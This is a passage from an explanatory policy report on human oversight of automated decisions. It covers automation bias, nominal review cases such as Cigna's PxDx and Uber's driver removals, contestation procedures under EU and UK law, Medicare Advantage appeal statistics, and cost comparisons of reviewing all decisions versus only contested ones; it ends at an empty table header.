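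The EDPS also wants organisations to record and analyse every override. But a court that sees only the overrides learns nothing about the files in which the reviewer agreed. To show that those reviews were real, the bank would need to log the officer's provisional judgement, the documents opened, the time taken and the reasons. The Polish case shows the risk in such logging, since people who expect punishment will avoid leaving a record that they disagreed. The Dutch regulator's answer is to check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes.

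### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, which is an error of omission. A loan officer would make this error by passing a forged payslip that the program didn't flag. A reviewer can also make an error of commission by following wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as refusing our applicant when the file contained proof that she had repaid the debt.

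In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly, and even the most experienced rated only about 45% correctly.

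Automation bias is harder to measure outside an experiment. According to an audit that the EDPS cites, Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the program, or its recommendations may usually have been right.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets were not noticeably better at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The mix of trials may explain part of this gap, because people have more chances to reject correct advice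 when most of the advice is correct.

#### Following the machine when it fits a prejudice

Selective adherence means following the machine's output when it fits one's own prejudice and overriding it when it doesn't. This can do more harm than simply deferring to the machine, because the reviewer corrects its mistakes about one group but not about another.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for both tendencies in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers with the help of a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

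In the larger of those two experiments, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They suspected that officials had become more alert to discrimination after the recent childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Their evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from the general public, and the officials' result suggests that it can change with circumstances.

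Professionals favour advice that matches their own view. In an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, *‘Just like I thought’* found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers may well reject a wrong recommendation, but they may also reject a correct one that would have countered their own prejudice.

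Research collected by Green (2022) in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* shows that, in real cases, American judges often overrode risk programs that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and detained them. The judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

#### The Commission's experiment on hiring and lending

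Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers stop a machine from discriminating. In their experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some saw no recommendations, while others saw recommendations from a system programmed to be fair or from one that was not. The researchers then held interviews and workshops.

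EU Policy Lab (2025), which is part of the Centre, reports that overseers were equally likely to follow the fair system and the unfair one. If they had filtered out discrimination, they should have followed the fair one more often. EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier described them as largely ignoring the advice. This suggests that the overseers weren't simply deferring to the machine. They failed to tell good advice from bad, and their own preferences continued to affect the decisions.

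The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. Correcting the system therefore helped applicants in a way that professional oversight of the uncorrected system did not. According to the EDPS, the participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A bank that wants its officers to catch discrimination would have to tell them explicitly that this is part of their job, and accept their decisions.

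### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Legal requirements for human review spread faster than the evidence for them. Green collected 41 policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green raised two objections to these policies.

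#### People do the task badly

Green's empirical objection is that most research finds people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Giving reviewers more authority does not solve this problem, because reviewers who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones will use it badly.

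Suppose the bank's program decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. An officer reviews them all and corrects 20 of the 50, a catch rate of 40%. If the officer also changes 2% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 19 new mistakes, so the review removes only one mistake overall. If the bank then buys a better program that gets only ten wrong, an officer who still changes 2% of the correct decisions will add about 20 mistakes, twice as many as the program made.

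The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, but then ask the operator to check that it is working.

The broadest later test supports much of this objection. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing among options, as a loan officer does. Adding a person tended to make the result worse where the AI alone was more accurate than people alone, but the combination tended to beat both where people were more accurate.

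The same analysis found that people with AI did better than people without it. A bank may therefore improve its officers' decisions by giving them a scoring program, even if adding officers to an accurate program makes decisions worse. For a legislator considering review of every decision, the relevant comparison is usually with the program alone.

Newer work treats automation bias as something design can change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. This weakens any claim that reviewers must fail in every setting, but it doesn't support a law that merely requires a person to be present.

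#### The requirement makes bad systems acceptable

Green also objects that promising human oversight makes people comfortable with systems that an agency should repair or abandon. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. It let judges consult the program in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green finds this circular, because courts have no reason to use a score that changes no sentences, and if the score does change them, the judge's discretion has not removed the errors that worried the court.

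In a starker example, Detroit's police chief admitted that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. After a false match led to a wrongful arrest, the chief blamed the investigators. Green would hold the people who chose the system responsible, since no amount of checking by detectives makes such a tool suitable.

European regulators now accept part of this argument. The EDPS states that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into use until someone has fixed it. This is hard to reconcile with older guidance that treats rare disagreement as a sign that the human is approving decisions without checking them. A very low overturn rate may mean that nobody is checking, or that the system is good, while a very high one may mean that the system is not fit for use. An organisation needs to know how many of the changes were right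 before it can draw a conclusion from either rate.

### Review in name only

The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to pick out claims for refusal. The program checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If there was no match, the claim went to a doctor to sign off the refusal. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

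ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in this way during two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

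The press drew these findings from internal documents and interviews, and no court has established them as fact. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. These points matter to a patient's health, but they don't explain how a doctor could weigh a file in about a second, and a patient whose claim fails may still have to pay the bill.

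Uber closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud. It maintained that people had made the decisions, saying that employees on a specialised team had examined the cases and that two of them had to agree before it removed a driver. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic. It therefore treated the removals as solely automated decisions, which entitled the drivers to an explanation of the logic behind them.

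The disagreement between the two courts shows that a second reviewer adds little protection in court if the controller can't show what either reviewer knew and did. A controller that wants to rely on reviewing every decision should therefore keep that evidence from the start.

The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, faced a similar demand from a regulator over the automated tools it uses to select cases for checks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had advised that organisations may make automated risk selections without a specific law if they first address the risk of discrimination and a person then makes a meaningful assessment. On 8 August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked the Belastingdienst for a plan under which a selection would have significant consequences only after such an assessment. The Belastingdienst summarised the criticism as follows: meaningful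 human involvement did not always follow a selection, or the administration could not yet prove that it did.

### What makes the review work better

Green wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. He does not conclude that machines should decide alone, and his proposal would allow humans to review every decision where reviewers have been shown to improve the outcomes. The evidence for conditions that might help reviewers is uneven.

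**Information the machine lacks** has the best support. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. These were real decisions by experienced workers, so the finding is more relevant to public agencies than most laboratory results, although it comes from one county.

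The finding also fits the pooled experiments, in which people and programs together did best where people had an advantage of their own. Loan officers may have one in unusual cases. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a report from the Berlin research institute HIIG, examined how front-desk staff, risk analysts and outside agencies work with scoring models, and concluded that real lives are often too complex for the models alone. Because the report describes how people work, it can identify where they know more than the models, but not how many decisions they improve.

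There is encouraging but narrow evidence for having reviewers **make a first judgement before seeing the system's output**. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several forms of cognitive forcing on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People followed wrong advice less often with cognitive forcing than when they simply received the advice with an explanation. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so a bank's officers will probably resist them. The effect may not be as large for officials with 60 files to clear by evening.

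Training reviewers helps somewhat. Showing them real failures of the system can reduce automation bias, according to research cited by the EDPS, and the Dutch regulator wants reviewers to know how often the system errs and for whom. But Green points to studies in which the bias persisted even after reviewers were trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Training is less useful than giving reviewers something to check the output against.

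**Explanations** have the most mixed record, though many policies rely on them. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a program, and they chose less accurately when it gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. Other research found that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and participants had something to gain from being right. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from explanations. An explanation can still be useful if it lets the reviewer check a fact. A loan officer who reads "Refused because of an unpaid debt of €2,000" can look up the debt, but "payment history: high impact" doesn't identify a specific fact to check.

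The evidence on **time and accountability** is older research, much of it from aviation and similar work. Studies reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* indicate that time pressure may increase overreliance and that people who expect to answer for their judgement show less automation bias. The EDPS recommends workload limits, rotation between tasks and rest periods after demanding decisions, but its checklist gives no measurements of their effect. Workload limits are still easy to defend, because a reviewer who has no time to read the file can't use any of the other safeguards.

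Giving the officer better evidence would probably help the loan applicant most. Before the officer decides, the bank could send the applicant the main entries behind a likely refusal and give her a few days to correct them. She would get a human decision without having to contest anything, and her proof of repayment would reach the officer in time to prevent the mistake. If she didn't answer, the officer would have to decide on the old record, but would know which entries to check.

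## Reviewing contested decisions, from notice to remedy

If the bank drops the loan officer and lets its program decide alone, it needs a procedure for applicants who contest a refusal. The procedure has to cover each step from telling applicants that a program made the decision to giving them the reviewer's answer. If the reviewer agrees with the applicant, the bank still has to correct the error for her and for anyone else whose settled debts the program counted.

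The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on such a procedure under the new British rules and consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells expected a final version in the summer (*AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, 2026). But on 13 November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so it is probably still a draft. The duties it explains have nonetheless applied since February.

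According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026), regulations in force since 12 May require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), will inform that code, according to its introduction.

### Contesting a decision and getting a human

Contesting a decision means giving a reason why it is wrong to someone who must respond to that reason and can change the result. The applicant could get a human reviewer and still not have contested the decision in this sense. For example, a bank employee might open her file, confirm that the program applied its rules correctly, and close the case without addressing her claim that she repaid the debt.

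*The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, treats contesting an automated decision as a form of due process, the principle that people should get a fair hearing when an authority acts against them. It compares designs on two points. The first is whether the law fixes the steps and deadlines in detailed rules or sets a general standard and lets each organisation work out the rest. The second is whether the law gives people only a procedure or also substantive rights, which determine when a challenge should succeed.

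The GDPR's right to contest is a general standard and mostly procedural, since Article 22(3) sets out neither the steps for contesting a decision nor the grounds on which a challenge succeeds. American law on credit card bills is much more specific. The Fair Credit Billing Act lists what counts as a billing error and gives the cardholder 60 days to dispute one in writing. The card issuer must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most.

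A general standard lets a bank fit the procedure to the decision, but it also lets the bank design the process customers use to challenge that decision. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, because anyone can see when an organisation has missed a deadline, but they work best when disputes are similar. A purely procedural right also gives our applicant limited protection. If the law leaves lending to the bank's discretion, the bank can hear her out, accept that she repaid the debt, and still refuse the loan. A patient whose insurer must follow published coverage rules has stronger grounds for a challenge.

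Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator as calling the British reform a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The draft chapter on those safeguards, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), accepts that people may make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the decision at the same time. A controller can therefore use a single procedure, provided it covers all three.

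The chapter also distinguishes human intervention from human involvement. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and helps determine whether the rules apply. Intervention comes afterwards, at the person's request. Spot checks don't count as intervention because the affected person can't start them. Re-examining one refusal in 20 is useful quality control for a bank, but it must still review an applicant's refusal if she asks.

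### From notice to complaint

An organisation can tell people about automated decisions in a general privacy notice, in the decision itself, or only when they ask. The British draft requires information specific to the decision and recommends explaining at the same time how to challenge it. The duty to inform covers every significant decision that is solely automated, including favourable ones. An applicant who got her loan at a high interest rate should therefore learn that a program set the terms, so she has a chance to object.

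Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. Drivers with persistently low ratings could be removed permanently. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch regulator found that Uber had broken the ban on such automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has appealed against the fine.

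That investigation began with 171 French drivers who complained through a human rights organisation. When complaints reach a company mainly through campaigners, lawyers or regulators, its own notices may not be working. The problem also occurs in recruitment. In March 2026 the British regulator reported on its contact with more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools. These employers did not consistently let candidates challenge decisions, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

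The notice also needs to give reasons that help a person find the mistake. In the draft's loan example, an applicant might need to know what data the program processed, what period they covered, what the program decided and which risk factors it identified. Our applicant could spot the old debt from that information, but would have to guess if the only reason given were "insufficient credit score". Vague reasons also make more work for the bank, because people may ask for a review simply to find out what happened. Many complaints that make no specific point suggest that the explanations lack detail.

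She then needs a way to ask for a review. An organisation has to choose the channel, the time limit, and whether someone else may complain on her behalf. Binns and Gallo, in *Fully automated decision making AI systems*, an earlier post for the British regulator, recommended that a web page showing an automated decision should include a link or clear directions to a member of staff who can intervene. The bank can count how many people abandon the complaint form. If many stop when asked for a scanned document, the form is probably deterring people with good cases as well as those with weak ones.

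EPIC, an American privacy organisation, told the regulator that its draft underestimates the time, resources and opportunities people lose when they contest wrong decisions, even when the process is clear. This objection applies to every step that requires the complainant to do something the organisation that made the decision could do itself. If a bank already has the complainant's application, for instance, it doesn't need to make her submit it again.

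### While the complaint is pending

An organisation can suspend a decision during the review or leave it in force. Suspension makes most sense when the decision takes away something the person already has. A benefit office can keep paying and a platform can leave an account open until a reviewer has looked at the case. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required welfare agencies to hold a hearing before cutting off benefits.

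A refused loan is different, because suspending the refusal would mean lending the money. The bank could instead hold the advertised interest rate for the applicant until it answers her. Under a similar compromise in the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates but still has to pay the rest of the bill.

Suspending a contested decision has drawbacks. A driver who is defrauding customers could continue for another month, and some people will complain only to gain time. A reasonable default would be to suspend decisions that cut off someone's livelihood unless the organisation can point to a specific danger in that case. The British chapter sets no rule on this, but the factors it says should shape the procedure include how far people can reverse or reduce a decision's effects within a certain time.

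An organisation can check its choice by looking at the complaints that succeed. If a reviewer restores a driver's account after six weeks, the driver has still lost six weeks' income. If this happens often, the review is correcting decisions too late to protect the people affected.

### The second look

The reviewer must be free to reach a different result. The British draft calls for a reviewer who has the training to understand the system's output, all the data the program used, and the discretion to alter the decision. An organisation also has to choose between checking whether the program made a mistake and deciding the case afresh. Checking for a mistake is faster, but a program can follow its rules perfectly and reach a bad result because the rules don't fit the person. A fresh decision catches such cases and makes it harder for the reviewer to defer to the score.

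An internal reviewer, such as a colleague in the lending department, knows the subject but may not want to embarrass the people who bought the program. An outside body is more independent but slower. Some systems use both, with an internal review first and an external one if the complaint fails.

A very low overturn rate is more worrying when reviewers see only contested decisions than when they see every decision. A loan officer who checks every application will mostly see correct results if the program is good. People who complain usually believe that something specific went wrong, so their files should contain more mistakes than average. If the bank's reviewers uphold 99% of contested refusals, they may be repeating the program's answer.

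#### New evidence

Under the British draft, the reviewer has to consider any information the applicant adds as well as the information the program used. The organisation can wait for her to supply new evidence, or ask her for the specific document that would settle the matter. Asking takes a little more work but helps people who don't know what counts as proof.

Some organisations demand evidence they already have. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) that health insurers had refused some treatments for lack of documentation, although the medical records in the case file were sufficient.

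Reviewers should also record why they changed a decision. If they reversed it based on the old file, the program or the first reviewer made a mistake. But if a new document changed the outcome, the application may only have been incomplete, and the remedy may be a better application form.

#### The deadline

British controllers must act on a request without undue delay and within one month. They can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but they must explain the extension within the first month. Even one month is much too long for someone waiting to leave hospital, though it may be tolerable for someone who wants a new kitchen.

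A law on contested decisions could set a shorter deadline for urgent cases, as American health insurance does for first decisions. In 2025, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US health programme for older and disabled people, had 14 days to answer an ordinary request for approval of treatment and 72 hours to answer an urgent one, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). If most answers to complaints arrive on the last permitted day, or extensions become routine, the organisation probably has too few reviewers.

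### The answer, the remedy and the next person

The organisation can reply with only the result or also explain it. The British chapter recommends keeping a record of how the human reviewed the decision, but doesn't specify what the reply must contain. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires a reasoned decision on each complaint and information about where the person can go next. A good reply addresses the complainant's own argument. If the applicant writes that she has repaid the debt, telling her that her score was below the cut-off doesn't answer her claim.

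Winning a review doesn't necessarily repair the harm. The bank can approve the loan from today or restore the terms she would originally have had, and it can also compensate her for what the delay cost. The British chapter on safeguards doesn't address this, though the general data protection rules let people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach. They also require a controller that corrects someone's data to tell the organisations it shared the data with about the correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Otherwise, the next lender may refuse her over the same debt. Repeat complaints from people who have already won are therefore a sign that the repair was incomplete.

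The last step is to correct the system for everyone else. Under the draft, controllers should monitor the outcomes of human reviews, because regular changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system. Binns and Gallo suggested adding corrected decisions to the training data, collecting better data or changing the features the model uses. For serious or frequent mistakes, they wanted organisations to suspend the system if necessary.

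If the bank adds only corrected complaints to the training data, the program might improve for the kinds of people who complain while repeating its mistakes about others. The bank could do more with a single successful complaint by searching its records for every refusal in which the program counted a repaid debt, and reopening those cases itself. This is the only step in the procedure that can help people who never complained. If reviewers reverse decisions for the same reason month after month, the bank is not doing this work.

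### Building systems that people can contest

Several of these steps depend on choices that engineers made long before the first complaint. The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in a 2019 paper on contestable systems that the right to human intervention means little if designers treat it as something to add at the end. Under the alternative, known as contestability by design, they plan from the start for people to question the system's decisions, much as the GDPR expects them to plan for data protection.

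Binns and Gallo write that people may be unable to contest a complex system's decisions when nobody can explain how it reached them. If a model combines hundreds of features in a non-linear way, the applicant has no obvious entry to object to, and the reviewer may not be able to find the mistake either. Binns and Gallo describe two kinds of mistake that complaints can reveal: those affecting outliers, whose circumstances differ greatly from those in the training data, and those caused by a design choice, such as sorting ages into bands of 20 to 39 when narrower bands would have produced a different prediction.

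The second kind shows how contesting a decision differs from correcting data. Every fact in a 38-year-old's file may be right, but her complaint is that the model treats her like someone of 21. A reviewer who can only check the entries cannot help her. For her to make that argument, the designers would have to document why they chose those age bands and give someone the power to change them. The British draft recommends an audit trail of the key decision points, so that people can understand the result and challenge it if necessary.

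A simpler model may be easier to contest but less accurate. Contestability by design doesn't determine how much accuracy an organisation should give up, and where a complex model makes far fewer mistakes, fewer people need to complain. The argument for contestability by design is stronger for logging, correction tools and clear interfaces, which make decisions easier to challenge without changing the predictions.

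### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage provides some of the best figures on what happens when millions of people can contest decisions. For many treatments, the patient's doctor must first get the insurer's approval, known as prior authorisation. If the insurer refuses, the patient or a representative can appeal to the insurer.

These figures show how people behave when a refusal stands unless somebody objects. They don't measure how often automated systems make mistakes. Insurers use AI to help review requests, but the inspector general's 2022 report describes clinical staff reviewing them, and the published totals don't separate automated refusals from human ones.

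Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, according to the most recent complete count, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of those refusals (about 470,000), and the other 3.6 million or so stood because nobody appealed. Insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals at least partly (about 380,000).

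The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) looks more closely at one kind of care. It covers 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024 on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which help people recover after a hospital stay. The table compares its results with KFF's.

| Requests | Share refused | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appealed refusals overturned |
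|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, six large insurers, standard requests, 2025 | 12% | No required figure | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, eight large insurers, standard requests, 2025 | 14% | No required figure | 47% |
| Federal insurance marketplace, eight large insurers, standard requests, 2025 | 18% | No required figure | 43% |

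The 67% for 2025 does not show that appeals became less successful, because it covers six insurers instead of all of them, leaves out urgent requests and gives more weight to insurers with more members. One of the six, Kaiser Permanente, overturned only 40%, while Centene overturned more than 90%. The new reporting rules don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or never received one.

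Overturn rates also vary by treatment. The same 19 insurers overturned 95% of appealed refusals for skilled nursing but 36% of those for long-term care hospitals, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Becker's reported in *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the June 2026 reports ignored wide differences in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. Those differences may be a reason to scrutinise such requests, but they don't explain why insurers reversed nearly all the skilled nursing refusals that people challenged.

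The design of the appeal may explain part of the difference between programmes. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to request it, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes in the table. KFF reports that the inspector general has suggested this gives insurers a reason to look carefully at the first appeal. Legislators who want internal reviewers to take complaints seriously could copy the arrangement.

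### What an overturn rate leaves unknown

The refusals that were appealed in 2024 probably contained a higher share of mistakes than the others, because doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and good records. We therefore can't conclude that about 81% of all refusals that year were wrong.

The overall share of refusals that a review would overturn has two parts:

overall share = (contest rate × overturn rate) + (1 − contest rate) × *u*

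Here *u* is the share of uncontested refusals that a reviewer would have overturned, which nobody has measured for 2024. The first part is 11.5% of 80.7%, or about 9%. From the appeal figures alone, the overall share could be anywhere from about 9%, if every uncontested refusal was right (*u* = 0), to about 98%, if every one was wrong (*u* = 1).

A random sample can narrow the range of possible error rates. For its 2022 report, the inspector general sampled 250 refusals of prior authorisation that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anybody had appealed. Experts reviewed the files and estimated that 13% of such refusals were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF found that in 2019 people appealed against 7.5% of refusals and won more than 80% of the time.

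Suppose both sets of figures describe the same 1,000 refusals. People appeal against 75 and win about 60, and the experts consider 130 wrong. If all 60 successful appeals are among the 130, another 70 wrong refusals remain among the 925 that nobody contested. Only about 8% of the uncontested refusals are wrong, compared with about 80% of the contested ones, but the uncontested refusals include more than half of all the mistakes.

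This calculation is rough, partly because the sample covered only one week and 15 insurers. The experts also judged whether a request met Medicare's rules, while an insurer may overturn a refusal because the doctor has sent a missing document. Such reversals would raise the overturn rate even though the original decisions weren't mistaken. Still, the example shows why a high overturn rate doesn't mean that most refusals are wrong, and why a low error rate among people who don't appeal can still leave many of them without treatment.

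People appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80%. If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have fallen noticeably. It did not, which suggests that many good cases went unappealed in 2019, and perhaps still do. This evidence is indirect, since the mix of patients, treatments and refusals also changed.

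One also can't estimate *u* by assuming that a lower appeal rate always means stronger appeals. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed 19.6% of refusals of ambulance transport in 2022 and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of refusals of medical equipment and won 63.9%, which fits the assumption. But they appealed 6.6% of refusals of hospital outpatient services and won 22.2%, so both the appeal rate and the success rate were lower than for ambulance transport.

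### Complaints to online platforms

The Digital Services Act provides for review of content moderation decisions when users contest them. A platform's software may remove a post or suspend an account without human involvement. Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. Small companies are generally exempt.

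Supervision is a weaker term than review. A platform might let software draft thousands of answers while an employee watches a dashboard, and argue that this counts as supervision. The test for meaningful human involvement, whether the employee could read the complaint and change the answer, is useful here too.

Almost all the errors that complaints about loans reveal are wrong refusals. But under Article 20, someone who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up. Reviewers can therefore learn about harmless posts that the software removed and harmful ones that it missed but somebody reported.

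Platforms have to publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and the median time they took. The reversal rate has the same selection problem as in health insurance, and a design change can shift it even if moderation stays the same. If a platform moves its complaint button from a help page to the removal notice, more people will use it, including many with weak cases. The reversal rate may then fall even though more users get their posts back, and a regulator who looked only at that rate would think the platform had got worse at correcting its mistakes. The act also requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, which can cover decisions that nobody contested.

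## What each design costs, and the efficiency objection

Organisations automate decisions mainly to save time and money, and human review reduces those savings. If a bank replaces 20 loan officers with a program and then hires 15 people to check its decisions, the bank saves only five salaries, minus the cost of the program.

A second form of the efficiency objection concerns the quality of decisions. If a program makes fewer mistakes than people, or treats similar cases more consistently, a reviewer who can change its results may make them worse. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped the tool under community pressure and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

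A legislator can answer the first form of the objection by showing that the corrections are worth the money. The second form is harder to answer because, if it is correct, review produces no overall improvement that could justify the expense.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A British lender's program refuses 100,000 applications a year, and 8,000 of those refusals are wrong. Reviewers cost £40 an hour. To keep the sum simple, this example also assumes that the lender has to review refusals but not approvals.

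Under all-decisions review, reviewers spend five minutes on each refusal before it goes out and correct 30% of the wrong ones. The work takes 8,333 hours, costs about £333,000 and corrects 2,400 mistakes.

Under contested-decisions review, 25% of the wrongly refused applicants and 3% of the rightly refused ones ask for a review. That makes 4,760 cases, of which 2,000 are wrong refusals and 2,760 are right ones. The reviewer spends an hour on each case and corrects 80% of the wrong refusals among them. This rate is higher because the reviewer has more time and the applicant supplies new evidence. The reviews cost about £190,000 and correct 1,600 mistakes.

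Reviewing only contested decisions costs less than reviewing every refusal, both in total and per correction (£119 instead of £139), but it leaves 800 more people with a wrong refusal. Correcting those 800 mistakes by reviewing every refusal would cost an extra £143,000, or about £179 each. That seems cheap for a mistake that would have stopped someone's benefits, but perhaps not for one that would have denied them a store card.

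### How many people have to contest

A short calculation gives the contest rate at which the two designs correct the same number of mistakes. Let *W* be the number of wrong refusals, *a* the catch rate when reviewers see every refusal, *k* the catch rate when they see only contested ones, and *q* the share of wrongly refused people who contest.

- Corrections under all-decisions review: *a* × *W*
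- Corrections under contested-decisions review: *q* × *k* × *W*

The two are equal when *q* = *a* ÷ *k*, which in the example is 30% ÷ 80%, or 37.5%. At that rate, 3,000 wrongly refused people would contest and 2,400 would win, as many as under all-decisions review.

*W* cancels out, so this break-even rate doesn't depend on how many mistakes the program makes. It doesn't depend directly on wages or review time either, although review time will affect the catch rates. If the two catch rates are the same, reviewing only contested decisions can match reviewing every decision only if every wrongly refused person contests.

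Cost has a separate break-even point. Reviewing every refusal would cost the lender £333,000, enough to pay for 8,333 one-hour reviews. Reviewing only contested decisions is therefore cheaper as long as fewer than 8,333 people, or about 8% of everyone refused, ask for a review.

The rough calculation for a real system, Medicare Advantage in 2019, suggested that successful appeals corrected at most 60 of every 130 wrong refusals, or 46%. A reviewer who saw every refusal would have needed to catch more than 46% of the wrong ones to be sure of doing better. But doctors often appeal for their patients, while loan applicants rarely have such help.

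### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one part of the example at a time. Costs are rounded to the nearest £1,000.

| Assumption | All-decisions review | Contested-decisions review | Break-even contest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
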